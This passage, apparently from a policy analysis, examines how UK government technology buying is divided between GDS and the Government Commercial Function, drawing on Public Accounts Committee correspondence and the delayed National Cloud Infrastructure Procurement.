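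GDS planned to set minimum security standards for suppliers and review relationships with the biggest ones, but the Cabinet Office's commercial staff negotiate with those companies. A company is more likely to accept a costly security requirement if the people negotiating its contract insist on it.

### Buying technology

The Government Commercial Function (GCF), based in the Cabinet Office, leads on government buying and shares responsibility for technology with GDS. In June 2025 the Public Accounts Committee found that only 15 of the GCF's 6,000 staff managed technology suppliers full time. *MPs ‘must wait’ for answers to concerns about departments’ tech procurement* (Dunton, 2025) reports that ministers accepted all the committee's recommendations but put off the details until December.

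Mian and Catherine Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, clarified the division of work when they wrote to the committee in May 2026. According to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026), GCF leads on the largest suppliers and on the commercial side of shared deals. GDS sets the technical requirements through its Digital Commercial Centre of Excellence, which also deals with smaller technology companies. A department manages any supplier that works only for it.

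The committee was "not yet reassured" that work the two officials had marked as finished was complete, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026). On 4 June, the committee asked how many of GCF's staff were digital experts and how many there should be. It also wanted departments to have more practical guidance on the whole process of buying technology. The reply was due on 2 July and is dated 10 July in the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Government Chief Commercial Officer at Cabinet Office* (2026). The committee published it on 3 September, six weeks after the closure of DSIT, one of the two departments that sent it.

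The boundary between GDS and GCF existed before the breakup, which replaced DSIT with DCMS on one side. For procurement, the strongest argument that Burnham missed an opportunity is that he could have removed the boundary by returning GDS to the Cabinet Office. The officials who had just agreed how to divide the work also had to explain the arrangement to new ministers at DCMS.

The National Cloud Infrastructure Procurement will be the biggest test of that agreement. GCF and GDS want to use the government's combined buying power to get better terms from cloud companies. Contracts worth £10 billion to £40 billion over ten years could depend on the procurement. In May, Little and Mian moved its completion from December 2025 to April 2027 so that officials could finish awarding the contracts. Trendall reported in July that the roadmap still had a target of around the end of 2026 for a central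 cloud contract. If this is the same programme, that target was already out of date before the breakup.

Little and Mian blamed the size of the programme and changes in leadership for another delay in the same work, and DCMS has since brought more new leaders. Departments still have to buy cloud services in the meantime. If some sign their own long contracts before April 2027, they will have less to gain from the shared one, and GDS and GCF will have less spending to bargain with.
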